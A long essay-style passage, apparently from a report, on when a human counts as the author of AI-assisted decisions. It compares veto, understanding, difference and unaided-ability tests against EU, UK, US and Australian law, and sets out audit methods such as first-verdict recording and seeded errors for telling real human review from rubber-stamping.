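A veto is easy to add, but it doesn't make anyone understand the decision or become better at making it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people using AI agents to write code. One participant understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so they accepted it and ran the test cases. That was a sensible check, but it could show only whether the program worked in those cases, not why. Another participant accepted code because writing it independently would have taken too long. The study concludes that leaving final approval to the user isn't enough to establish meaningful responsibility.

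The officer needs practice deciding files alone to keep her unaided ability, and this either leads to more mistakes or takes more time. If she decides 100 files alone, she will make about 10 mistakes, against about 2 for the system. The bank can avoid most of the extra mistakes by comparing her answers with the system's afterwards and reviewing the disagreements, but this takes longer because she and the system both decide every file. The careful officer already works this way. She keeps her understanding and her ability, but fails the difference test on every file where she and the system agree.

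### Combining the tests

If a rule required passing all four tests, nobody in the table would qualify as the author. The careful officer would qualify only on files where she departed from the recommendation.

Requiring someone to pass several tests together can look more reasonable if unaided ability isn't one of them. *What Makes Creation Human?* sets four conditions for creative control over work made with AI. The creator's reasons must be able to change as the work develops, she must evaluate the changes, they must alter what happens next, and she must be able to reject the system's direction and start one that it didn't offer. These conditions resemble the understanding, difference and veto tests, but apply to a process rather than a single result. Under them, someone who can't paint may author a picture if she leaves the execution to the AI and keeps the judgement. They fit novels and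 films better than loan decisions, because an officer who refuses someone in ten minutes has little time for her reasons to develop. According to the paper, meeting the conditions isn't enough to establish authorship.

Requiring a person to pass only one of the tests is too lenient, since everyone in the table would qualify as an author, including a woman who has never heard of the meeting. Unaided ability can't be enough, because every retired credit officer in the country could have judged the applicant's file, and none of them refused him. A bank under this rule would also choose the easiest test and pass it by giving everyone a button.

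Another approach is to score each test from 0 to 1 and set a threshold for the average. Suppose one officer judges every file herself and happens to agree with the system each time, while another decides by tossing a coin. Both have a full veto, which scores 1, and both would be right on 90% of files alone if they tried, which scores 0.9. If we score the first officer 0 for difference and 1 for understanding, and the second the reverse, both average 0.725, so no threshold can separate them.

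Requiring a minimum score on each test avoids that result, because the coin-tosser scores zero for understanding. But any minimum for difference also disqualifies the officer who agrees with the system. A better rule would compare how often she departs from the system with how often a competent person would. If a competent person would depart on about 15 files in 1,000, then both 0 and 200 departures are reasons to look more closely, though neither is proof. The difference test would then be a warning sign rather than a condition of authorship.

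Thresholds can also vary with the stakes. It seems reasonable to expect more understanding from someone who refuses a mortgage than from someone who declines a lunch. But then the standard depends on why we are asking.

### Choosing a test by purpose

*What Makes Creation Human?* cites Davidovic's argument that what counts as meaningful human control depends on the purpose that control serves. What counts as authorship may also depend on the purpose it serves.

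The veto test matters most for blame, because it is unfair to blame someone for an outcome she couldn't have prevented. The officer who can't override the system is therefore not to blame if a refusal turns out to be wrong, though the bank may be. An officer who signs without reading the file fails the understanding test, but we blame her for that failure, because reading the file was her job. The interviewer can be at fault for a careless score, but hardly for the pass mark. We can blame the inbox owner for a careless instruction only if she could have known what the agent would do with it.

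Credit depends most on the difference test, as long as the difference came from the person's judgement. If the temp's die happens to correct one of the system's mistakes, the temp has helped the applicant but deserves no praise. The careful officer would get no bonus from an employer who rewards improving on the software, because she agreed with it, but a colleague might admire how well she judged the file. Ye describes a similar split in journalism, where someone can understand and stand behind an article but lose credit for it once others learn that AI helped.

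*What Makes Creation Human?* also reports a complaint by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use AI get blamed for bad results but struggle to claim full credit for good ones. This is partly unfair, but it also results partly from using different tests for blame and credit. The officer who signs without reading could have stopped a bad decision but contributes nothing to a good one, so she can deserve blame for the first without deserving credit for the second. The careful officer has a stronger complaint if observers treat her the same way.

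**Legal validity.** People need to know at once whether a decision is valid, so validity can't depend on a long study of the decider's habits. The veto test matters most here, in the sense that someone with authority must have been able to withhold the decision and chosen to issue it. Whether she changed anything is usually irrelevant. For contracts that software forms by itself, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) deals with who should be treated as having acted and with unexpected actions in separate articles.

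Understanding matters more when a court has to interpret a document. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that even if a human's review is enough to make an AI-written legal text law, no determinable intention lies behind the words the AI generated, so a judge can't interpret them by asking what their author meant. One could reply that any such problem existed before AI, because legislators often vote for clauses that someone else drafted and that few of them have read closely.

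When the goal is to keep people's skills, the test that matters is unaided ability, though only as a guide to the future. A hospital that wants its doctors to cope when the software fails has little reason to care who authored last week's diagnoses. The officer who signs without reading passes today, but she isn't practising and may not pass next year. The patient fails, but that doesn't matter because nobody relies on her to plan knee operations.

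Choosing the test by purpose makes sense of most of the table, but it can be abused. A bank could tell the regulator that its officers make the decisions because they have a veto, then tell the officers when setting bonuses that the software makes the decisions because the officers rarely change anything. It would be fairer to fix the purpose, and therefore the test, before anyone knows whether the decision turned out well.

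Some disagreements would remain even then. People who think a decision is someone's own if she made it for her own reasons will say that the officer who can't depart refused the applicant, while people who think control is essential will say that the bank refused him and she wrote the letter. The two groups may agree about every fact and that she isn't to blame.

The same kind of dispute arises over AI-assisted writing. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) discusses an editorial that lists five conceptions of authorship, based on composing the text, having the idea, directing the work, staying engaged with it, and being accountable for it. The editorial sees some merit in each and leaves the choice to its commentators. In a companion essay, Earp, Guernon and Porsdam Mann claim authorship of a text that an AI system drafted, admit that readers may contest the claim,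 and attach the full record of how they produced the text.

The inbox owner could do something similar. If she finds the meeting in her calendar, she can tell the host that her agent accepted it and show him the instruction she gave. Reasonable people will disagree about whether she then owes him an hour of her time or only an apology, depending partly on whether they think he should have wondered who was answering.

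## Tests that the law already applies

Unlike the inbox owner and her host, a regulator has to settle who made a decision, because several laws give people extra rights against decisions that software made alone. These laws usually define only automated decisions and treat all others as a person's work. Each definition still relies on some idea of what the person has to contribute, which we can compare with the four tests.

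According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess someone's behaviour. A European directive extended the idea beyond the courts in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

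### Token human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

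A human can therefore matter at two points, as LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains for the UK's version of the rule. Human involvement determines whether a decision was solely automated, and human review is a safeguard for people who face an automated decision. The credit officer acts at the first point when she signs, and a colleague who reopens the plumber's file after he complains acts at the second.

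Under guidelines that the EU's national data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click to approve an automated decision, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated.

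The requirement of authority is the veto test, and the requirement to consider the data is part of the understanding test. The regulators can hardly have meant the difference test by "actual influence on the result", although the phrase resembles it, because the careful officer fails that test on the 980 files where she agreed with the system, and nobody would call her review a token gesture. They were more likely thinking of the officer who signs without reading and so follows the recommendation whatever the file contains.

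The two officers leave identical records, so a regulator needs some way to tell them apart. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, suggested one while the UK was still applying the EU rule. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised firms to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated.

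The largest fine under Article 22 so far involved a simpler case. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, temporarily if it suspected fraud and permanently if customer ratings stayed too low. Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a company spokesperson said its policies include human reviews. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the Dutch regulator holds that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was neither.

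### When the score is already the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another issues the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

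If SCHUFA was right that only the lender made the decision, nobody had to explain the score to the loan applicant. The GDPR requires whoever makes an automated decision to give meaningful information about the logic involved, but the lender generally wouldn't have that information, which SCHUFA held. The CJEU avoided this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

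The bank could have lent to OQ despite her score, so under the veto test the refusal was the bank's decision. The CJEU instead relied on the fact that banks nearly always refused loans to people with low scores. This reasoning is closer to the difference test, but it measures the system's influence rather than the human's.

Suppose the credit officer's recommendations came from an outside agency, and she follows 285 of its 300 recommended refusals, or 95%. The CJEU gave no percentage, but 95% could well be "almost all cases". The figure is the same whether or not she reads the files, so the agency's score could count as an automated decision even though a competent person had judged every applicant.

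That result is not odd, because after SCHUFA a refusal of credit can contain two decisions, the agency's score and the bank's refusal, and the first can be automated while the second has a human author. The ruling gives the applicant somebody who must explain the score, as intended, but leaves open who authored the refusal.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers in-house scores. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved and that a narrow reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. The officer's bank both runs the system and signs the letters, so an applicant already has one company to ask. But the CJEU also gave "decision" a broad meaning that fits an in-house score just as well.

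### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", a definition fully in force since 5 February 2026. Companies may now leave most kinds of significant decision to software alone, provided they tell the people affected and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

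The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. Anyone judging whether a case qualifies must consider how far profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, produced the decision. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to Douer and Meyer's causal share, because it treats the system's contribution as a matter of degree. But the Act sets no scale, and a decision could rest almost entirely on a profile that a careful person had checked.

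The same section of the Act has a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This is almost exactly the veto test. An intelligence officer who approves every recommendation unread still had that opportunity, so the decisions aren't entirely automated, whereas a credit officer who did the same would probably not have been meaningfully involved.

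The ICO has tried to specify what "meaningful" requires. Its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists five things that the human should do or have. The table compares them with the four tests and applies them to the two officers.

| The reviewer should | Closest test | Careful officer | Officer who signs unread |
|---|---|---|---|
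| Assess the decision at a point that ensures actual impact on the outcome | Difference | Yes | No |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Veto | Yes | Yes |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Veto | Yes | Yes |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Understanding | Yes | Yes |
| Take into account the relevant data | Understanding | Yes | No |

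The first "yes" for the careful officer depends on what "actual impact" means, since she changed nothing on most files. An example in the draft suggests that she passes. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement although the manager acted as the flag suggested. The manager's review seems to count because it could have changed the outcome when it took place.

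The draft is stricter about whose involvement counts and when. The human should meet the criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough, and she has to act before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. The head of lending who set the 40% limit would therefore have no meaningful involvement in refusing the plumber, although Walton would say that setting the limit was one of the judgements that matter most.

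The guidance was probably still a draft in mid-November 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO planned a final version for the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts must take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

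### What thirty employers believed

The ICO published a report on recruitment on the same day as the draft. It drew on work with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates themselves. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were using the software to make solely automated decisions.

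In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated. A manager using the same software for every candidate can therefore be meaningfully involved in some results but not in others.

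This is a sensible way to apply the understanding test. It protects rejected candidates, who need it most because successful candidates rarely ask who decided. It also means a firm can't settle once, for its whole hiring process, whether a human or the AI system made the decisions.

Surveys of firms are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely effects, cites a government survey in which 84% of firms using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. It also cites a finding that 1% of businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO says that many firms classify their systems as decision support, and infers that truly automated decisions are rare because many systems retain some human involvement. Its own findings on recruitment are a reason to doubt this, because most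 of the employers there would also have said that people made the decisions.

### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulator has written a definition that a business can check itself against. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. Human involvement requires a reviewer to do or have three things:

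- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision
- review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The officer who can't depart from the recommendation fails the authority requirement, however well she understands the file. The officer who signs without reading doesn't meet the requirement for analysis. The careful officer meets all three requirements even if she never disagrees with the system, because the rules don't require her to change anything.

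In *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency responds to public comments on its rules. Some commenters objected that an earlier draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, and that the narrower wording would exempt any business with the bare minimum of human involvement. They wanted the rules to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority, and to require a thorough description of how the system reaches its output. The agency declined, replying that analysing the output already includes devoting the necessary time to it, and that a business can't exempt itself from the rules by self-certifying.

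The agency is logically right, since analysing a file takes time, but the commenters' version would have been easier to enforce. If a bank gives its officer 1,000 files for a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each. An inspector could object to that figure directly under a rule about time, but under the adopted rule has to show that the officer didn't analyse the files, and can use the figure only as evidence.

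The first requirement is also narrow, because it concerns the output and not the subject matter. A temp at a bank can learn in a morning that it refuses anyone whose score shows more than a 5% chance of missing three payments. She then knows how to interpret and use the score, although she couldn't assess a borrower without it.

### Measuring the software's influence in New York City and Colorado

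New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a bias audit of certain hiring tools and tell candidates about them. It covers a tool if the employer uses its score or recommendation "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

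Whether the rules apply depends on the weight of the tool, which the employer chooses, and not on what the interviewer understands or could refuse. In the earlier case of the interviewer, suppose a model had scored the candidate's test. The test counted for 60 points and the interview for 40, so the law would apply. If the employer changed the split to 50 and 50, the tool would no longer outweigh the interview, and the law probably wouldn't apply.

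Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, though. Suppose the two scores are added and the pass mark is 60. The model's scores range from 10 to 50, while a cautious interviewer gives everyone 24, 25 or 26. A candidate with 36 or more from the model passes whatever the interviewer's score, and one with 33 or less fails. Her score affects the result only for candidates with 34 or 35. Measuring causal share would reveal this imbalance, but the city's rules don't account for it. Some commenters in California said that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around the New York law.

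The rules under Colorado's privacy act, in force since 2023, are unusual in having a separate category for token human review, between solely automated processing and processing that involves a human. For a human to be *involved*, she must meaningfully consider the data or the output and have authority to change or influence the outcome. If she looks at the output without that consideration, the processing is merely human-*reviewed*, and consumers keep the same right to opt out as they have when no human takes part.

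Colorado's separate AI act of 2024 covered systems that are a "substantial factor" in an important decision. As first passed, it counted an AI output as a substantial factor if the output assisted in making the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and returned to the subject in 2026, so this wording is most useful as an example of drafting. The definition is broad because any recommendation that an officer reads before deciding could alter the outcome. Careful review by the officer doesn't exempt a decision, so the bank gains nothing by exaggerating her part.

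### Whether anyone reached a conclusion

American law applies the understanding test to medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not classified as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a device however clear its explanations are.

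The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software that advises clinicians, revised in January 2026, recommends that makers describe the software's logic and data in plain language. In the 2022 version, the agency expected such software to offer several options, but it now tolerates a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

This test applies to the product and its intended use. A doctor who never opens the explanation doesn't turn the software into a device, though she may be negligent under other law. The exemption therefore establishes only that clinicians could understand the reasons, not that any clinician does.

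An Australian court looked instead at what had gone on in an official's mind. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich had a large tax debt and had been negotiating with the tax office. An officer entered some details into a computer, which used a template to produce a letter saying that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid, and the office then told him that the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

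Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to excuse him from the interest. Two of the three judges disagreed, reasoning that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never reached that conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automated systems, and that officials shouldn't be able to disown a letter by pointing to what they had been thinking.

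The majority's test resembles Walton's demand that the judging must actually take place. The effect of failing such a test varies. In Europe, a finding that no human was meaningfully involved gives the applicant more rights, whereas the finding that no human had reached a conclusion in Pintarich's case took away the benefit of a letter he had relied on. If the same reasoning applied to a public lender, an officer who signed without reading might have made no decision, and a refused applicant could struggle to find anything to appeal. Some Australian statutes avoid this by deeming a computer's decision to be an official's, which is the purest form of the role view.

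Copyright and patent law also have tests of human authorship, but for works and inventions. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and the US Copyright Office takes the view that prompts alone generally give a person too little control over the result to make her its author. Patent law requires conception, which means that the inventor formed a definite idea of the complete invention in her own mind. These tests are closer to the difference test than the rules on automated decisions are, because they depend on what the person contributed, and approval is not enough. If an AI system drafts the plumber's refusal letter and the officer reads his file and signs the letter, the refusal can legally be hers even though the text has no author.

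### What the rules have in common

The table shows the feature of each rule that comes closest to each test. A dash means that the rule contains nothing similar.

| Rule | Difference | Veto | Understanding | Unaided ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Influence on the result | Authority to change the decision | Considers the relevant data | "Competence", undefined |
| SCHUFA ruling (CJEU) | How often a low score leads to refusal | – | – | – |
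| UK general rule | Extent of profiling | – | – | – |
| UK intelligence services | – | Opportunity to accept, reject or influence | – | – |
| ICO draft guidance | Actual impact on the outcome | Ability and authority to alter it | Training and use of relevant data | – |
| California | – | Authority to change the decision | Interprets and analyses the output | – |
| New York City | Weight of the tool's output | – | – | – |
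| Colorado privacy rules | – | Authority to change or influence | Meaningful consideration | – |
| Colorado AI act, as passed in 2024 | Output capable of altering the outcome | – | – | – |
| US clinical software | – | – | Can review the basis of the advice | – |
| *Pintarich* | – | – | Somebody reached a conclusion | – |

The word "meaningful" in the UK's general rule presumably covers both authority and attention, so the rule requires more than it appears to. Where drafters spell out what the human must do, they nearly always require both the power to change the decision and some review of the case. This makes sense for a rule about individual decisions, because an officer who signs without reading could pass a test of authority alone, and an officer who can't change the decision could pass a test of review alone.

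No rule in the table requires a human to change outcomes, which is probably wise because a quota for overriding the system would cause mistakes. Some rules, including the SCHUFA ruling and the New York and Colorado laws, do depend on how much difference the software makes to the outcome. But a large influence by the system doesn't imply a small influence by the person, as the case of the employer's address in a private flat showed.

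Almost none of these tests require a person to be able to make the decision without the system. The EU guidelines mention competence but don't explain whether it means with or without the system, and the British and Californian criteria concern understanding the system's output. Where people do have to prove that they can do the work, it is usually because of professional licensing. A doctor has to qualify before she treats anyone, but she doesn't have to show ten years later that she could still manage without the software. Most people who approve loans or shortlist job candidates don't need such a licence.

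### Meeting the wording with an inattentive reviewer

A bank that wanted its decisions to look human on paper could do most of what is needed in a week. It could write into the officer's contract that she may reverse any recommendation, and send her on a one-day course on how to read the score and when it tends to fail. It could also put the applicant's full file one click away and add a box she must tick to confirm that she has considered it. She could then tick the box 1,000 times without considering the files.

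The bank can give the reviewer authority, training and access to the data once, and prove it with documents. She has to analyse each file separately, and her tick is the only record that she did. If she ticks without doing the analysis, the bank has, on a proper reading, still broken the rules in the UK and California, where a reviewer must actually take the data into account. But if an applicant complains, the bank can produce a contract, a certificate and a signed confirmation for his file. He can produce only a refusal that matches the recommendation, and a careful officer would have sent him the same refusal.

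A firm like the bank can set up a process in good faith, meet every requirement that it can put in writing, and still leave the software to make most of the decisions. The employers in the ICO's report seem to have believed that their managers were deciding, and the manager who glanced at the red candidates had the training and the power to review them more carefully. Experiments on unused vetoes suggest that giving people the power to disagree does little to make them use it.

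Part of the problem is that, in both the EU and the UK, a firm escapes duties by claiming that a human was involved, so it has a reason to make the claim and little reason to test it. The ICO offers employers a more candid alternative, which is to accept that the decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards. This might also take less staff time. At five minutes a file, a genuine review of 1,000 applications takes about 83 hours. If one in ten of the 300 refused applicants contests the result and each review takes half an hour, the bank needs 15 hours.

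The reviewers of those 30 files would at least know what to look into, because each applicant would have told them what he thought was wrong. No human would judge the other 270 cases. The plumber would get his loan only if he found out that the bank had recorded his income as €2,000 and then complained.

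## Measuring authorship in working systems

An auditor needs evidence that the bank doesn't normally keep to tell a careful credit officer from one who signs without reading. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that regulators will choose between checklists, experiments and mixtures of the two. A checklist can confirm that the officer has authority, training and a working override button, while an experiment can show whether she notices and corrects bad recommendations. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while keeping its appearance, and these would pass many checklists.

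### Recording her judgement before she sees the advice

The plain difference test needs no experiment. The auditor compares each recommendation with the letter sent and finds that they differ in 20 of 1,000 files. To learn how the officer reached the other 980 decisions, he can hide the recommendation until she has entered her own verdict, then show it and let her make a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this sequence of first judgement, advice and final decision as a classic design in research on AI advice.

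If her verdict is a number, the auditor can calculate the weight she puts on the advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A woman would have offered a plumber €10,800 on her own, and the system suggested €9,000. If she settles on €9,900, the weight she gave the suggestion is the change she made divided by the change the system suggested, −900 / −1,800, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she kept her own figure and 1 if she adopted the system's.

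The ratio is unreliable when the system's suggestion is close to the person's first figure. Suppose the system suggests €10,700 and she then lowers her offer to €10,500 because she has spotted another debt. The weight is 3, though the advice hardly affected her. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, dropped cases with a gap of less than five units and limited every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. Participants then gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI system and 0.44 to a human expert. A second method, which gives more influence to cases with large gaps, produced a weight of 0.55 for both. An auditor should therefore choose the formula before seeing the data, or the bank may choose the more flattering one afterwards.

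When the officer can only approve or refuse, the useful figure is the share of disagreements in which she switches to the system's answer. The table compares the careful officer with a follower who is right on 90% of files when working alone but usually gives way to the system. Of the follower's 116 initial disagreements, 60 are assumed to be with recommendations to refuse.

| | Careful officer | Follower |
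|---|---|---|
| First verdicts that differ from the recommendation | 20 | 116 |
| Of these, verdicts she changes to match it | 0 | 96 |
| Final departures | 20 | 20 |
| Causal share calculated from first verdicts | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Causal share calculated from final decisions | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two officers have the same causal share in the final decisions, but their first verdicts show a difference. The follower's share drops from 0.57 to 0.15 once she sees the screen, while the careful officer's doesn't change.

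This doesn't show that the follower was wrong to defer, since the system is right in about 98 of those 116 disagreements. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes how much people rely on advice from whether they rely on it when they should. The second is harder to measure because the bank would have to know who was right. It learns whether an approved applicant repays only after months or years, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

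Researchers on reliance usually set aside cases in which the person's first judgement and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in such cases whether the person relied on the AI system or on her own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several schemes, and when the person and the system make the same mistake, one scheme counts it as over-reliance while another leaves it out. An auditor interested in authorship should keep the cases of agreement. The dispute is about the careful officer's 980 agreements, and a verdict she entered before seeing the screen is good evidence that she reached it herself.

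First verdicts on 100 random files take a little over eight hours at five minutes a file. The bank can't save time by asking for first verdicts only on the 300 recommended refusals, because the request would reveal the recommendation.

The procedure fails if the officer types "approve" every time without reading, which would match the system on 70% of files. It can also change the behavior it measures. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection regulator, describes an experiment in which the quality of doctors' diagnoses depended on the quality of the advice they received, regardless of whether they thought it came from AI or a person. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had no chance to form a view first, rather than out of deference to software. If so, asking the officer for a first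 verdict makes her more independent on those files than she was last month. That is a reason to ask for one permanently, but it makes the audit a poor guide to her past decisions.

### Planting bad recommendations

The auditor can use one dummy file to test whether the officer's software accepts a reversal. To find out whether her reversals last, the auditor can check whether a manager later undid any of the 20. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends this kind of later analysis, along with examining the quality of overrides and how often reviewers escalate cases.

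An auditor can test whether a reviewer with a veto actually uses it by inserting wrong recommendations on purpose, called seeded errors. Suppose he inserts 30 and she catches none. If her true catch rate were *p*, she would miss all 30 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.095. He can therefore say with 95% confidence that she catches at most about 10% of such errors. If she catches 15, her true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. With 30 seeded errors, the auditor can identify a reviewer who checks nothing, but he can barely tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

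The catch rate alone also rewards people who reverse recommendations at random. Signal detection theory corrects for this by comparing the hit rate (the share of bad recommendations she reverses) with the false-alarm rate (the share of good ones she reverses). It converts each rate into standard deviations with a function written *z*, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

| | Seeded errors caught, of 30 | Good recommendations reversed, of 1,000 | d′ |
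|---|---|---|---|
| Selective officer | 15 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Suspicious officer | 15 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Temp with the die | 5 | 167 | 0 |

The first two officers catch the same number of errors, but the second reverses twenty times as many good recommendations to do it. The temp can't tell good recommendations from bad ones (d′ = 0), so she catches her five errors by luck.

The time the reviewer spends on each file is easy to record. If she closes a ten-page file after four seconds, she didn't read it. But a file may stay open for ten minutes because she went for coffee, so only short times are informative. Barot notes that people who have very little time to decide tend to follow the algorithm closely, so short times may also reflect the workload the bank has set.

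Someone has to stop every seeded refusal before the letter reaches a real applicant. The seeds must also be believable, but a bank auditing itself may choose errors that nobody could miss, such as an applicant born in 1890. Adding thirty seeds to 1,000 files would raise the number of bad recommendations from 20 to 50, and an officer who notices the increase may check files more carefully. One seed per 1,000 files would barely change the error rate, but at 1,000 files a week the auditor would need thirty weeks to plant thirty.

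The bank can reuse the seeded cases for training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, advises firms to test the review process on a sample of decisions and to log each challenge or override, along with what the reviewer considered.

### Prompts that make people reflect

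If a bank's loan officer misses the seeded errors, the bank might try prompting her to stop and think before she accepts a recommendation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used seeded errors to test two such prompts on 214 people recruited online. Each participant reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated.

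Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt, rated it again and wrote down any problems. One group of 45 had to say what the plan took for granted, and another group of 50 had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. Another 59 answered both prompts, and 60 answered neither.

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the group given the question about assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, meaning acceptance of work that contains an error. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question reduced overreliance most effectively, but the group's rate differed significantly only from that of the group that considered a failed step. None of the prompts did significantly better than giving no prompt.

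A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no prompt, at 0.45 to 1. It also found feedback more accurate on the tasks with errors, although the raw figures show the opposite. The analysis may have been predicting mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case it would support the headline finding after all. Until someone settles this, the study isn't strong evidence that either prompt helps.

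The study is more useful as a warning about what to count. The assumptions group changed its ratings most often, but Ghosh and colleagues say that a changed opinion is not enough to show that a prompt worked. People who answered both prompts found them more helpful than the other groups found theirs, but did not catch significantly more errors. A bank that judged a prompt by how often officers changed their minds, or by how much they liked it, could easily keep the wrong one.

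### Asking what would have changed her mind

To apply the understanding test, the auditor can stop the officer after 20 random files and ask what fact would have reversed her decision. For the plumber she might say, "If he were back on full pay." A week later the auditor adds a copy of the file to her queue under another name, with full pay but otherwise unchanged, including the recommendation to refuse. If she approves it, the reason she gave has some influence on her decisions. If she refuses again, she either made up the reason or gave the recommendation more weight.

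The auditor can also return a few old files to the loan officer with a reason she didn't give. For example, she might have written "falling income" and now find "too many recent applications for credit" in the file. If she defends the new reason, her later explanations are poor evidence of why she made her decisions. Choice blindness experiments suggest that some people notice a swap and play along, so the auditor should ask her at the end whether anything looked altered.

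At 15 minutes per file, 20 files take the officer and the auditor five hours each, and the auditor needs to know enough about credit to write convincing changes. Asking which fact would have reversed the decision is also too easy a test where the bank has clear rules. Anyone who knows about the 40% limit can work out what income would have got the plumber his loan, without having thought about his case before. The test with the altered copy is harder to fake, but it depends on deceiving staff. If the bank warns them that it sometimes alters files, as it probably should, they will start looking for alterations.

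### Working without the system

To test a loan officer's unaided ability, the bank can hide the AI system's recommendation on 50 random files and have two experienced colleagues judge the same files. If the loan terms are flexible, she should write down her own offers before she sees any list from the system. The auditor can also remove the best offer from a few lists and see whether she notices.

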